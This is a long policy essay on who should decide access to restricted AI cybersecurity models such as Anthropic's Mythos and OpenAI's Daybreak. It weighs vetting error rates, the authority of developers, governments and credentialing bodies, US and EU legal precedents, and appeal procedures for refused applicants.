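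Developers could also vet applicants separately and honour each other's refusals. A malicious applicant would then have to fool all five, which would happen once in 100,000 attempts. But one developer's mistake would be enough to exclude a legitimate applicant from all five, and this would happen to 23% of them, or about 2,260 people. A shared list of refusals therefore needs stricter evidence than a single developer's decision.

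All the figures for independent vetting assume that developers' mistakes are unrelated, but in practice they are correlated. Any developer that used Persona, the identity-checking service OpenAI uses, would tend to make the same errors as OpenAI. A forgery that fooled Persona once would probably work again, and a genuine applicant whose face no longer matches her old passport photo would fail with every developer that used it. Relying on the same sanctions lists or accreditations has a similar effect.

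If the developers' decisions are correlated, the outcome is closer to that of a shared credential. Suppose that half the time all five decisions depend on one identity check and come out the same way, and that the other half they are independent. A malicious applicant then gets in somewhere about 25% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 41%), and 2.5% of legitimate applicants can't get in anywhere. Five developers who buy the same identity service could therefore come close to having a single gatekeeper, without a published standard or anyone responsible for the combined result.

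Attackers can also learn from each refusal. Someone whose invented client list fails at one developer can bring a better one to the next, or reapply to the same developer a week later if its rules allow. That would raise the chance of getting access from at least one developer above what the simple calculation gives. A shared examiner would have an advantage because it would see both versions of the list.

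### What the companies have published

The error rates above are invented because nobody has published real ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly reported how many users they admit. Neither appears to have said how many people applied, how many it refused, or how many refusals it later judged wrong.

Anthropic has also published results from the users it approved. Help Net Security reports that more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities found with Mythos were rated critical or high severity. This is good evidence that giving defenders access helps, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate defenders Anthropic wrongly refused.

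OpenAI has acknowledged one set of errors, in which a technical fault removed some people's Daybreak Blue access. A notice in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* describes those affected only as a limited set of users. OpenAI also doesn't tell applicants why they failed, so outsiders can't learn much from the complaints.

Evidence on misuse is slightly better. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a small group without approval had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, and Fortune (2026) adds that one of them was reportedly a contractor for the company. Vetting customers doesn't stop people who get access without applying. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that restricted access is only as secure as the developer's systems, its contractors and every partner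 organisation. This is true whether developers, governments or independent bodies approve the applicants.

For approved users, the most relevant source is Anthropic's threat report from September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model without permission. At first sight this is an encouraging record for Mythos, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

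- Anthropic selected the cases as the most notable ones it had found, so the report isn't a complete count.
- It can include only misuse that Anthropic detected. A patient user who left no obvious trace wouldn't appear.
- Before October the Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet, and both appear in the misuse cases. The statement about Mythos therefore doesn't rule out misuse by people whom the older programme had verified.

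Glasswing's membership, about 200 organisations in June, is also too small to show much about how well the vetting works. If Anthropic had picked that many organisations at random, with no vetting, from a pool as dangerous as the one in the example, there would still be about a 67% chance that none was malicious. A clean record over a few months would therefore be weak evidence that the vetting works.

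Even a full investigation may not settle whether a user was malicious. In the reseller case, Anthropic conceded that it couldn't know for certain what the research was for. Some of the scientists may have been doing ordinary work on a disease found in their country. The worked example assumes that the applicants can eventually be sorted into 20 malicious and 9,980 legitimate ones. Real programmes will have cases that nobody can classify, and their error rates will partly depend on how the gatekeeper counts those cases.

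Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Ee and Kraprayoon note that managed access reduces transparency, which makes developers' claims hard to verify. Neither Anthropic's published rules for its programme nor OpenAI's guide to Daybreak verification mentions an independent audit of the company's decisions. The US government has published even less about its trusted partners, and no professional body yet decides who gets a restricted model, so there is no record of such decisions to examine. Without comparable figures on how often each arrangement wrongly refuses or admits users, nobody can show that any of the three is more accurate than the others.

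### Testing a gatekeeper

Both error rates can be measured, at least roughly. To estimate wrongful refusals, a developer could give a random sample of refused applications to independent examiners, who would investigate each one much more thoroughly. Wrongful admissions are harder to measure because successful impostors go undetected, so someone has to submit fake applications deliberately. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar test of a model's safeguards, in which a team that had no part in designing them tries to get past them, with extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. An application form could be tested the same way.

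The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has used fake companies to test a government gatekeeper. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission granted it within 28 days without visiting the company's supposed premises. The investigators withdrew a second application when a state regulator said it would inspect the site. In 2016 the office tried again with three fake companies and obtained one licence. Officials who visited the sites turned down the other two.

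Five applications are too few to give a reliable error rate, and a foreign intelligence service could build a more convincing company than the investigators did. But the tests revealed a specific weakness, approving companies without visiting them, and showed that a site visit could uncover problems that were not evident from the paperwork. The outside auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire by the end of January could run the same kind of test on access programmes, if their contracts allow it.

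## By what right the gatekeeper decides

Even if a gatekeeper rarely made mistakes, people could still object that nobody had authorised it to decide. Being able to spot dangerous drivers at a glance, for example, does not give someone the right to confiscate their licences. Developers, governments and professional bodies each have an answer to this objection, but each answer justifies only some of the decisions they would make.

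A developer can claim the right to decide because it owns the model. Customers use Mythos under a contract, on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and a business can generally turn customers away unless it breaks discrimination or competition law. This argument works well for most products, but less well for those that people can't easily do without. English judges decided centuries ago that an innkeeper with a free room couldn't turn travellers away at will, since they might have nowhere else to sleep. A contract also covers only the parties who sign it, which excludes most of the people an attack would hurt.

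A government can claim a public mandate. Voters choose legislators, legislators pass a statute and officials apply it. Officials who act without a statute have a weaker claim. For example, an elected president signed the executive order of 2 June, but Congress never voted on it.

Professional bodies base their claim to decide on expertise. Experienced penetration testers are probably the best judges of who is competent at it, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. In the worked example with 10,000 applicants, the gatekeeper turned away about 28 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stopped. Whether that is too many depends on how much society fears ransomware compared with delays to defenders.

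Four questions help to test all three claims: whether the gatekeeper publishes its criteria, whether it gives reasons for its decisions, whether anyone can remove it, and whether the people affected have a say.

### What developers say about their own authority

Anthropic defended its first access list in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*: "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." It chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. That is a good reason for including Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why one water company got access and another didn't.

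OpenAI sounded more modest. At the end of April its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company should not be among the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" or of what has the highest priority. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that she also said OpenAI would take some guidance from the White House. The modesty was good marketing, because OpenAI was announcing wider access while Anthropic was being criticized for limiting Mythos to a small group. OpenAI has continued to decide Daybreak applications itself.

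Eight weeks later the government did help decide who got OpenAI's tools. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees a government-curated access list wasn't sustainable in the long term. A company can consistently want advice about priorities without wanting officials to approve its customers. But Baker had seemed to offer to share the decision, and OpenAI disliked the first serious attempt to do so.

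Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than Baker in questioning his own authority. In a television interview reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025), he said that he and a few other AI leaders should not be in charge of the technology's future. When asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had.

His proposals for outside control, though, mostly concern models rather than users. In June he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments and that Trump's order should go further, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he proposed five rules for Congress, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models,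 and the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying one whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. None of the rules in the summary covers who may use a restricted model.

Anthropic has come closest to offering that decision to someone else in its April launch announcement, which suggested that in the medium term an independent body, bringing together companies and public institutions, might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in general. The suggestion didn't mention access decisions. Six months later Anthropic launched its three-tier programme and kept nearly all the decisions.

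### How far a developer's own rules bind it

Anthropic now does fairly well on the first question, because anyone can read its criteria, but it can change them whenever it likes. In October it listed five kinds of factor that might keep an organisation out, including its caution about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. By the start of December it had removed the list from its published rules. A police contractor that is refused access can't tell whether Anthropic has stopped using those factors or only stopped publishing them.

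Anthropic also admitted the earlier members of Project Glasswing before it had published any criteria for individual applicants. Under the October rules, organisations already in the project moved into Specialized Access, the top tier, without needing new approval for the current models, while newcomers have to go through the joint review with the US government. There may be good practical reasons for this, since it would be foolish to cut off a company halfway through fixing its code, but it means the top tier includes organisations that Anthropic picked informally.

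Anthropic promises to email applicants a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't promise to explain a refusal. OpenAI doesn't tell applicants why they failed.

TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports that Amodei has said his company can fire him. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. This is a stronger check than most companies have, and it might work well if Amodei became reckless. But the trustees are not accountable to anyone outside the company, and an applicant who is refused access has no vote. OpenAI's history suggests that such powers can also fail in practice. Its board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

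Outsiders can sometimes influence a developer by complaining loudly. In early June AI researchers objected to safeguards against distillation that Anthropic had hidden from users. According to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible on 11 June. The correction was quick, but it depended on the critics having an audience, and a small testing firm that Anthropic turns away is unlikely to have one.

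### An emergency decision

Some critics of Glasswing object to the whole arrangement, however carefully Anthropic runs it. When a company alone decides who may use a model that can break into most software, it also decides who gets to prepare before attackers have the same tools. That makes it an arbiter of strategic technology, a role that would normally belong to a public authority. In April, Anthropic had no agreed criteria and didn't have to account for its choices to anyone.

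Better criteria wouldn't fully answer this objection, because any useful criterion contains a political judgement. Suppose Anthropic promised to serve "credible defenders" first. An American company might take these to be the firms whose software most Americans use, while someone in a small country might think first of their own government's cybersecurity agency. Neither is making a technical mistake, so more technical expertise wouldn't settle the disagreement.

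The reply is that Anthropic couldn't avoid deciding. Once Mythos Preview existed, the company could release it to everyone, nobody or a selected group, and each option was a choice about who would have the capability. No public body had offered to choose instead. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had briefed several federal agencies before the announcement, so the government had a chance to make a proposal.

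When the White House took a position, it offered no procedure. Anthropic wanted to let in about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to 120, but in late April the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an unnamed official, that the administration was against it. One reason was the risk of misuse. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without degrading service for existing federal users, including the NSA. The White House was therefore speaking partly as a customer worried about its own service. A public body with a published ranking of defenders might have weighed the NSA's needs against those of a hospital network.

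The reply seems right about April, but it is a much weaker defence of a permanent arrangement. A ship's captain may throw other people's cargo overboard in a storm, but that doesn't let him decide what they ship the next year. By October Anthropic had found time to write detailed criteria, and it could have asked an outside body to approve them or to hear from the people they excluded.

The objection also applies to professional bodies. If "credible defender" is a political category, a panel of penetration testers has no more right to define it than Anthropic does. The panel can judge whether an applicant fits a definition, but a legislature, or an agency acting for one, would have to supply the definition.

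### A threshold nobody outside can see

Governments have the best claim to make political choices, provided that the public can find out what they chose. RUSI, a think tank, argues that the US arrangement fails this condition. It describes what is happening as securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle can settle it outside ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that advanced AI deserves attention from security agencies, but it objects that under the June order a classified threshold determines which models the rules cover and an undisclosed list determines who gets them early. In its view, "trusted partner" can be a political designation rather than a technical one.

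RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. Both kinds of request must state their legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A request for access to the model must also give reasons.

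The Act also publishes a threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Any developer can estimate whether its model exceeds that threshold without asking an intelligence agency.

Articles 91 and 92 cover evaluators, so a hospital can't use them to get Mythos. But they do show that a government can demand sensitive access under public rules and explain each demand. A refusal letter to a user could likewise name the rule, its purpose and the facts the official relied on. European law is an incomplete model even for evaluators. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

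There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the American test secret. The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to whether it can hack a bank. A direct test of hacking skill is more informative, but developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the detailed results might help attackers. These are not reasons to hide the criteria for judging whether a partner is trustworthy. The US pathogen programme uses public conditions and, where necessary, secret evidence about individuals. RUSI likewise accepts that some procedures may have to stay classified, but wants governments to share and standardise as much as they can.

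Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who decided. When GPT-5.6 launched in June, OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration would get the model. In July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases. That seemed to contradict the story's two sources, though the denial may have covered only releases and not customer lists. Either way, a firm that didn't get access that summer couldn't have known whether to blame OpenAI or the White House, and voters can't hold a president accountable if nobody admits making the decision.

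### When a request works like an order

The June order describes its scheme as voluntary. But how free a developer feels to decline depends on what else the government can do to it, as Anthropic learned early in 2026.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In an interview at the end of February, Amodei defended those two limits and argued that Congress should set formal ones (The Singju Post, 2026). By then the administration had decided to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The main law behind such designations lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or subvert military systems through its products. Contractors must then keep those products out of the military work the designation covers. Anthropic, however, was an American company openly disputing contract terms, and The Next Web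 calls the designation unprecedented.

In March a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. It found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing the contract and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction doesn't seem to have settled the dispute, because in late April the White House was still drafting a measure to let federal agencies work around the designation.

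The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, but it also changed what later requests about access meant. When an official asks a developer to delay a launch or drop a customer, the developer knows without being reminded that the government buys its products, controls its exports and has already tried to blacklist one company that refused. Without the common standard that RUSI wants, each developer faces this pressure alone. Developers also have an incentive to agree, since early cooperation may help them win government contracts.

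This may be why OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, but it may also have partly shared officials' worry about the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. Quartz reports that the restricted launch went beyond the framework in the order, which dealt with testing models before release. The Stimson Center argues that access restrictions deserve scrutiny if measures against AI risk can also serve as political leverage over companies. That seems fair even if officials always meant well, because outsiders can't tell a sincere safety request from a threat when officials make either one by phone.

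Developers would be better off with an open order. Anthropic could fight the designation because it was in writing and stated a legal basis that a judge could examine. OpenAI would have had much less to take to court, only a request that it had accepted. For the same reason, a statute that lets officials block a customer through a written order that gives reasons might leave developers freer than a voluntary scheme backed by unspoken threats.

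### Public power in private hands

Developers could choose to accept CREST's verdict on every applicant without giving it public power, because a company may take advice from whomever it likes. But if Congress required developers to obey a credentialing body, a private organisation would be exercising public power, and American constitutional law limits such delegation.

The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had passed a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and bound every other producer in the scheme to those hours. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they regulated.

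The coal scheme was also formally voluntary. Producers paid a 15% tax, and those who joined got nine-tenths of it back. The Court said that someone who does something to avoid a financial penalty hasn't agreed to it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a law that let developers ignore a credential but fined them for doing so. A law that gave developers who honoured the credential extra protection from lawsuits would be harder to classify, since it offers a reward.

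Congress passed a new version of the law, which the Court upheld in 1940 in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*. Boards of coal producers still proposed minimum prices, but they now helped a federal commission that could approve, reject or change their proposals.

The Court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate that telecoms companies must pay. The challengers argued that the private company was in effect setting a tax. The justices disagreed by six votes to three, because the FCC kept the final say. The FCC appoints the company's board and can revise its estimates. The company may not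 make policy and must ask the FCC what unclear rules mean. Anyone who objects to the company's decisions can appeal to the FCC.

A binding credential for AI users could copy most of this:

- An agency would adopt the eligibility criteria, perhaps from a draft by the professional body, and could change them.
- The body would examine applicants, and would refer cases that the criteria don't clearly cover back to the agency.
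- The agency would appoint or approve the body's board, so that established testing firms couldn't vote on whether to admit their competitors.
- The agency could overturn any single decision.

Existing bodies would have to change most on the second and third points. CREST's member firms fund it and play a large part in running it. That is normal for a trade body, but if CREST were the only way to get attack tools, it would look uncomfortably like the coal producers of 1935.

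Withdrawing a credential raises a harder problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, probably couldn't expel a firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Expulsion could otherwise destroy the business before any public official had looked at the case. This was a preliminary ruling by one court, and a testing firm might survive without restricted models. But the issuer of a credential that every developer accepts is in a similar position, and a firm that is attacking a hospital can't be allowed to keep its access while an agency reviews the decision.

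The two kinds of authority can be combined here. The developer that catches the attack can close the firm's account at once, because it owns the model and its contract allows this. The credentialing body can warn other developers, which can suspend the firm under their own contracts. Only the withdrawal that would bind every developer has to wait for the agency.

The agency must also be able to disagree with the experts it supervises. Without its own specialists, it will approve whatever the professional body recommends. The courts might accept that arrangement because the agency would formally have the final say, but in practice the testers would decide how much risk the public bears.

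## What a refused applicant can do

Applicants whom OpenAI turned down for Daybreak in the summer of 2026 could do almost nothing about it. In August OpenAI told applicants that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that its support staff could neither override nor explain a result. Yet in its refusal message, OpenAI invited anyone who suspected a mistake to contact support.

The wording had softened by late November. Applicants may now try again if the verification screen offers another attempt. OpenAI no longer explicitly rules out appeals, but it doesn't offer them, and support staff still can't change a decision or describe the checks behind it. *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI's general guide to such checks, lists common reasons for failure, including a blurry document, an ineligible organisation and a technical issue during submission. OpenAI rules out a manual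 override even for technical issues, which aren't the applicant's fault.

Users who have received a warning about their OpenAI account can appeal by email or through a form, and OpenAI promises to review the request. So the company already has people who reconsider decisions about users, but they apparently don't reconsider decisions about Daybreak.

### Three kinds of failure

Complaints on OpenAI's forum show some of the ways its process can go wrong, but not how often it does, because people who get approved without trouble rarely post about it.

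An applicant can be refused even after their identity document is accepted. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who already belonged to Anthropic's programme reported passing Persona's identity check and then failing OpenAI's verification. A staff member replied that there were no retries, although the researcher had already retried four or five times, as the screen instructed. The researcher suspected that an accidental earlier application for an organisation's account had caused the refusal. If so, a one-sentence explanation might have solved the problem.

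Other users lost approvals they already had. On 19 August several people in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported losing Daybreak Blue access without notice, because of the technical fault for which OpenAI apologised. One user, who had held access for more than a month, verified again as instructed and was then found ineligible. Support confirmed that the fault had caused the original loss, but said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user failed verification three times and then couldn't start the process at all.

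In the third kind of case, nobody answers the applicant's question. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had captured the data passing between their browser and OpenAI. They asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly, and said they weren't seeking an appeal. By their account, support kept replying that appeals weren't available.

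OpenAI may have been right to refuse some of these people. But none of them could find out whether OpenAI had judged them untrustworthy or a software fault had blocked them. An appeal would have helped OpenAI find out too.

### A new application or an appeal

A refused applicant can apply to Anthropic again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. This helps a testing firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but a firm that thinks Anthropic misread its certificate can only send it again and hope a different reviewer reads it. Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted, and someone who applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets that lower tier while the review continues.

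People whom Anthropic removes altogether have a better way to appeal. Banned users can log in and fill out an appeal form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review. The company's Safeguards team receives both. Anthropic sets no deadline for a reply, and in late November it warned that replies were taking longer than normal. These appeals cover whole accounts, and Anthropic's rules for the verification programme mention no appeal for a member who loses access only to the restricted tier.

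According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users get several attempts at the identity check and can then ask a person to look at the problem. Anthropic also uses Persona, and Anthropic's staff can open the records Persona holds when they review an appeal. That is roughly what the third forum user wanted from OpenAI.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period. Most of these users had probably never applied for a restricted model, so we can't assume that penetration testers would have the same success rate. The low rate could mean either that nearly all the bans were correct or that the reviews were cursory.

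### The parts of a fair procedure

A fair procedure usually has six parts:

- Notice: the person learns what the gatekeeper has decided and when it takes effect.
- Reasons: the person learns enough about the grounds to know what to dispute.
- A chance to respond: the person can submit evidence and arguments, and somebody has to consider them.
- A neutral reviewer: someone who didn't make the first decision, and who gains nothing by upholding it, looks at the case.
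- A time limit: the reviewer must answer by a certain date.
- A remedy: the reviewer can change the result.

Each part is much less useful without the others. An applicant who doesn't know the reasons has to guess what evidence to send. In August, refused Daybreak applicants could write to support as often as they liked, but the people reading their messages had no power to help.

American courts decide how much procedure a government owes someone by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials concluded that he had recovered. They sent him their tentative reasons and invited a written reply, then stopped the payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing in person before they did so. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

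1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. What the government has at stake, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost because the decision to stop his payments rested mostly on medical reports, which people can dispute in writing, and because he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won it.

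The parties had also argued about how often officials got such cases wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court warned that bare statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair, a caution that also applies to Anthropic's 3%.

If a government agency refused a small testing firm access to a model, the firm might lose a contract. Wrongful refusals would be common if the agency's error rates resembled those in the worked example, where about 97% of refusals were wrong. The government would have a strong interest in keeping exploit tools away from criminals. The test would probably favour written reasons and a written reply, which cost little, over a full hearing. If a firm appeared to be attacking a hospital, the agency could suspend it first and hear its side afterwards, because the danger of waiting would outweigh the harm of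 a few days without access.

This firm would first have to show that it had an interest the Constitution protects. An applicant for a benefit that officials may grant or refuse as they like usually has no such interest, though an existing licence holder often does. New applicants would have a much stronger claim under a statute that promised access to everyone who met its criteria.

### Why the Constitution doesn't bind OpenAI

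The due process clauses bind federal and state governments but generally not private companies, even those that supply something essential. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company in Pennsylvania cut off a woman's power for alleged non-payment, and she claimed a right to notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against her, although the state regulated the company heavily and may have given it a monopoly. OpenAI has much looser ties to the state than the electricity company had.

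The position could change if an official effectively makes the decision. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier together with the US government, so a refused applicant could argue that officials had forced the refusal. To prove it, the applicant would need to know who had objected, and Anthropic doesn't promise to tell them.

Ordinary law can also require private companies to follow fair procedures. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer had removed a doctor from its lists of approved physicians without giving a reason. California's Supreme Court held that he had a right to fair procedure if he could show that the insurer was powerful enough for removal to significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, so a penetration tester they refused might try the same argument. It would be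 difficult to win today because testers can still work with other tools, but the argument gets stronger as restricted models become a normal part of the job. A professional body whose credential every developer required would be even more exposed to such a claim.

### When the reasons are secret

Governments often say they can't explain a refusal without revealing intelligence. Two American courts considered that argument in 2014, and both required more openness than the government had offered.

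Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks, objected. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, and nobody showed the company the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a federal appeals court held that the government had to tell Ralls what it was deciding, show the company the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond with a rebuttal. The government could withhold the classified evidence.

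Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's findings in such cases, but the court decided that it could still review the procedure. This could matter for AI, because the export control law that apparently lay behind the June directive against Anthropic also excludes most judicial review. A company that gets an order without details might still be able to argue that the government owed it an explanation. But Ralls had an advantage over most applicants because it already owned the property. It also won only a fairer procedure, and later agreed to sell the projects in a settlement.

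*Latif v. Holder* concerned the no-fly list, a secret US government list of people whom airlines may not carry. Thirteen people who had been unable to board flights sued in 2010. They had already used the government's complaint process, which ended in a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. A federal court in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and found a high risk of error, because officials relied on evidence that the person affected had no chance to correct.

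The court ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, give reasons detailed enough to answer, and consider any reply. For secret material, the judge suggested an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with security clearance. She accepted that the government might sometimes be able to disclose nothing, but it would have to decide that case by case.

In October 2014, after more than four years of litigation, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. This doesn't prove that officials had wrongly listed all seven. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the government's revised procedures, which some of the plaintiffs were still challenging.

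An agency that refused a testing firm could do the same, for example by disclosing a suspicious company registration while withholding an intercepted message about the firm's owner. The pathogen programme already lets a judge read secret evidence privately. But applicants for AI access would need much faster decisions than Latif got, because a restriction that holds back attackers for only about eight months will usually have lost its purpose before a court rules.

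### The European two-stage model

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires private companies that run online platforms to hear users' complaints, and then lets users take the dispute to someone outside the company. Online platforms are services, such as social networks, that store what users post and spread it to the public.

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes their post or suspends their account. The platform must handle the complaint promptly, give a reasoned answer and reverse the decision if the complaint is justified. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software.

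Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex case, and charges users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses doesn't normally have to pay the platform's costs. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must take part in good faith, and the user can still go to court.

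These articles probably don't help someone whom Anthropic refuses. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but deciding who may use an exploit-writing model is very different from moderating what people publish. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law might be more useful to an individual in Europe. It limits decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and in many such cases the person can demand that a human review the decision. It is unclear whether being refused access to one security tool is significant enough.

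A law on AI access could copy the two stages with some changes. Ninety days is far too long for a defender who loses access in the middle of an attack. The outside body would need experts who can recognise a forged client reference. Its decisions would probably have to bind the developer, at least on matters of fact such as whether a certificate is genuine. The developer could keep the right to refuse someone over a danger the body hadn't considered, if it explained its reason to the body.

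### How many attackers an appeal would let in

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, vetting refuses 499 legitimate people and 18 malicious ones. Suppose they all appeal, and the reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals but also admit 10% of the malicious applicants.

- Of the 499 legitimate applicants, 399 gain access and 100 stay out.
- Of the 18 malicious applicants, 1.8 on average, or about 2, gain access.

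The appeals reverse four-fifths of the wrongful refusals, but they also nearly double the number of malicious users who get access, from the 2 whom the original vetting missed.

Dividing 399 by 1.8 gives about 222, so the appeals do more harm than good only if one wrongful admission is more than about 222 times as harmful as one wrongful refusal. If a refusal costs a legitimate firm $10,000, the average wrongful admission would have to do more than about $2.2 million of damage. A ransomware attack on a hospital can cost more than that, but many malicious users would achieve nothing, get caught early or have used another model anyway. If one in 20 caused $20 million of damage that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the average would be $1 million and the appeals would be worth having. If one in five did, the average would be $4 million and the appeals would do more harm than good.

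A gatekeeper's decision to vet at all also implies a view of how bad a wrongful admission is compared with a wrongful refusal. Vetting turns away about 28 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops, so it makes sense only if a wrongful admission is at least 28 times as bad. Anyone who puts the ratio between 28 and 222 should want both vetting and appeals. A ratio above 222 would be easy to justify for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, but very hard to justify for Daybreak Blue, which unlocks little attack work.

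Better reviewers can make appeals worthwhile even for quite dangerous tools. If reviewers wrongly admitted only 1% of malicious applicants, the break-even figure would rise from 222 to about 2,200.

The result also depends on who appeals. In early 2025, users appealed only about 5% of Anthropic's account bans. If 5% of the 499 legitimate applicants appealed while all 18 malicious ones did, only about 20 legitimate people would gain access, and the break-even figure would drop to 11. Security professionals would surely appeal more often than the owners of spam accounts. Still, a developer that hides its appeals process will hear mostly from the most determined applicants, some of whom have bad motives.

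Letting refused applicants reapply repeatedly may be riskier than letting them appeal. If each attempt were independent and had a 10% chance of success, a malicious applicant would have about a 52% chance of being approved within seven further attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a careful developer keeps earlier applications. But a single appeal, in which a reviewer reads the whole file, still gives a malicious applicant fewer chances than a new application every week.

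### Whether reasons teach attackers to pass

Developers have a serious argument for saying little about why they refused an applicant. If Anthropic told a sham testing firm that its client reference had failed because the client's web address was only two weeks old, the next sham firm would use an older one. An organised group can collect explanations from many applications and work out the whole test, whereas an honest applicant needs only one explanation.

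The argument applies to some reasons for refusal much more than others. Telling an applicant that the name on her certificate doesn't match the name on her account teaches her almost nothing about how to deceive anyone. American banking law makes a similar distinction. A lender that refuses someone credit generally has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, but a bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspected money laundering is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

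OpenAI gives partial reasons in one situation, when users lose individual access because their plan or account security no longer qualifies. It shows them the problem and how to fix it. It could also explain refusals caused by expired documents, mismatched names or missing evidence, without revealing signs of fraud. But if every innocent applicant gets an explanation, an impostor who gets none knows that the developer suspects him. The developer can reduce this problem by giving any ordinary reason that applies and warning in every letter that there may be other reasons.

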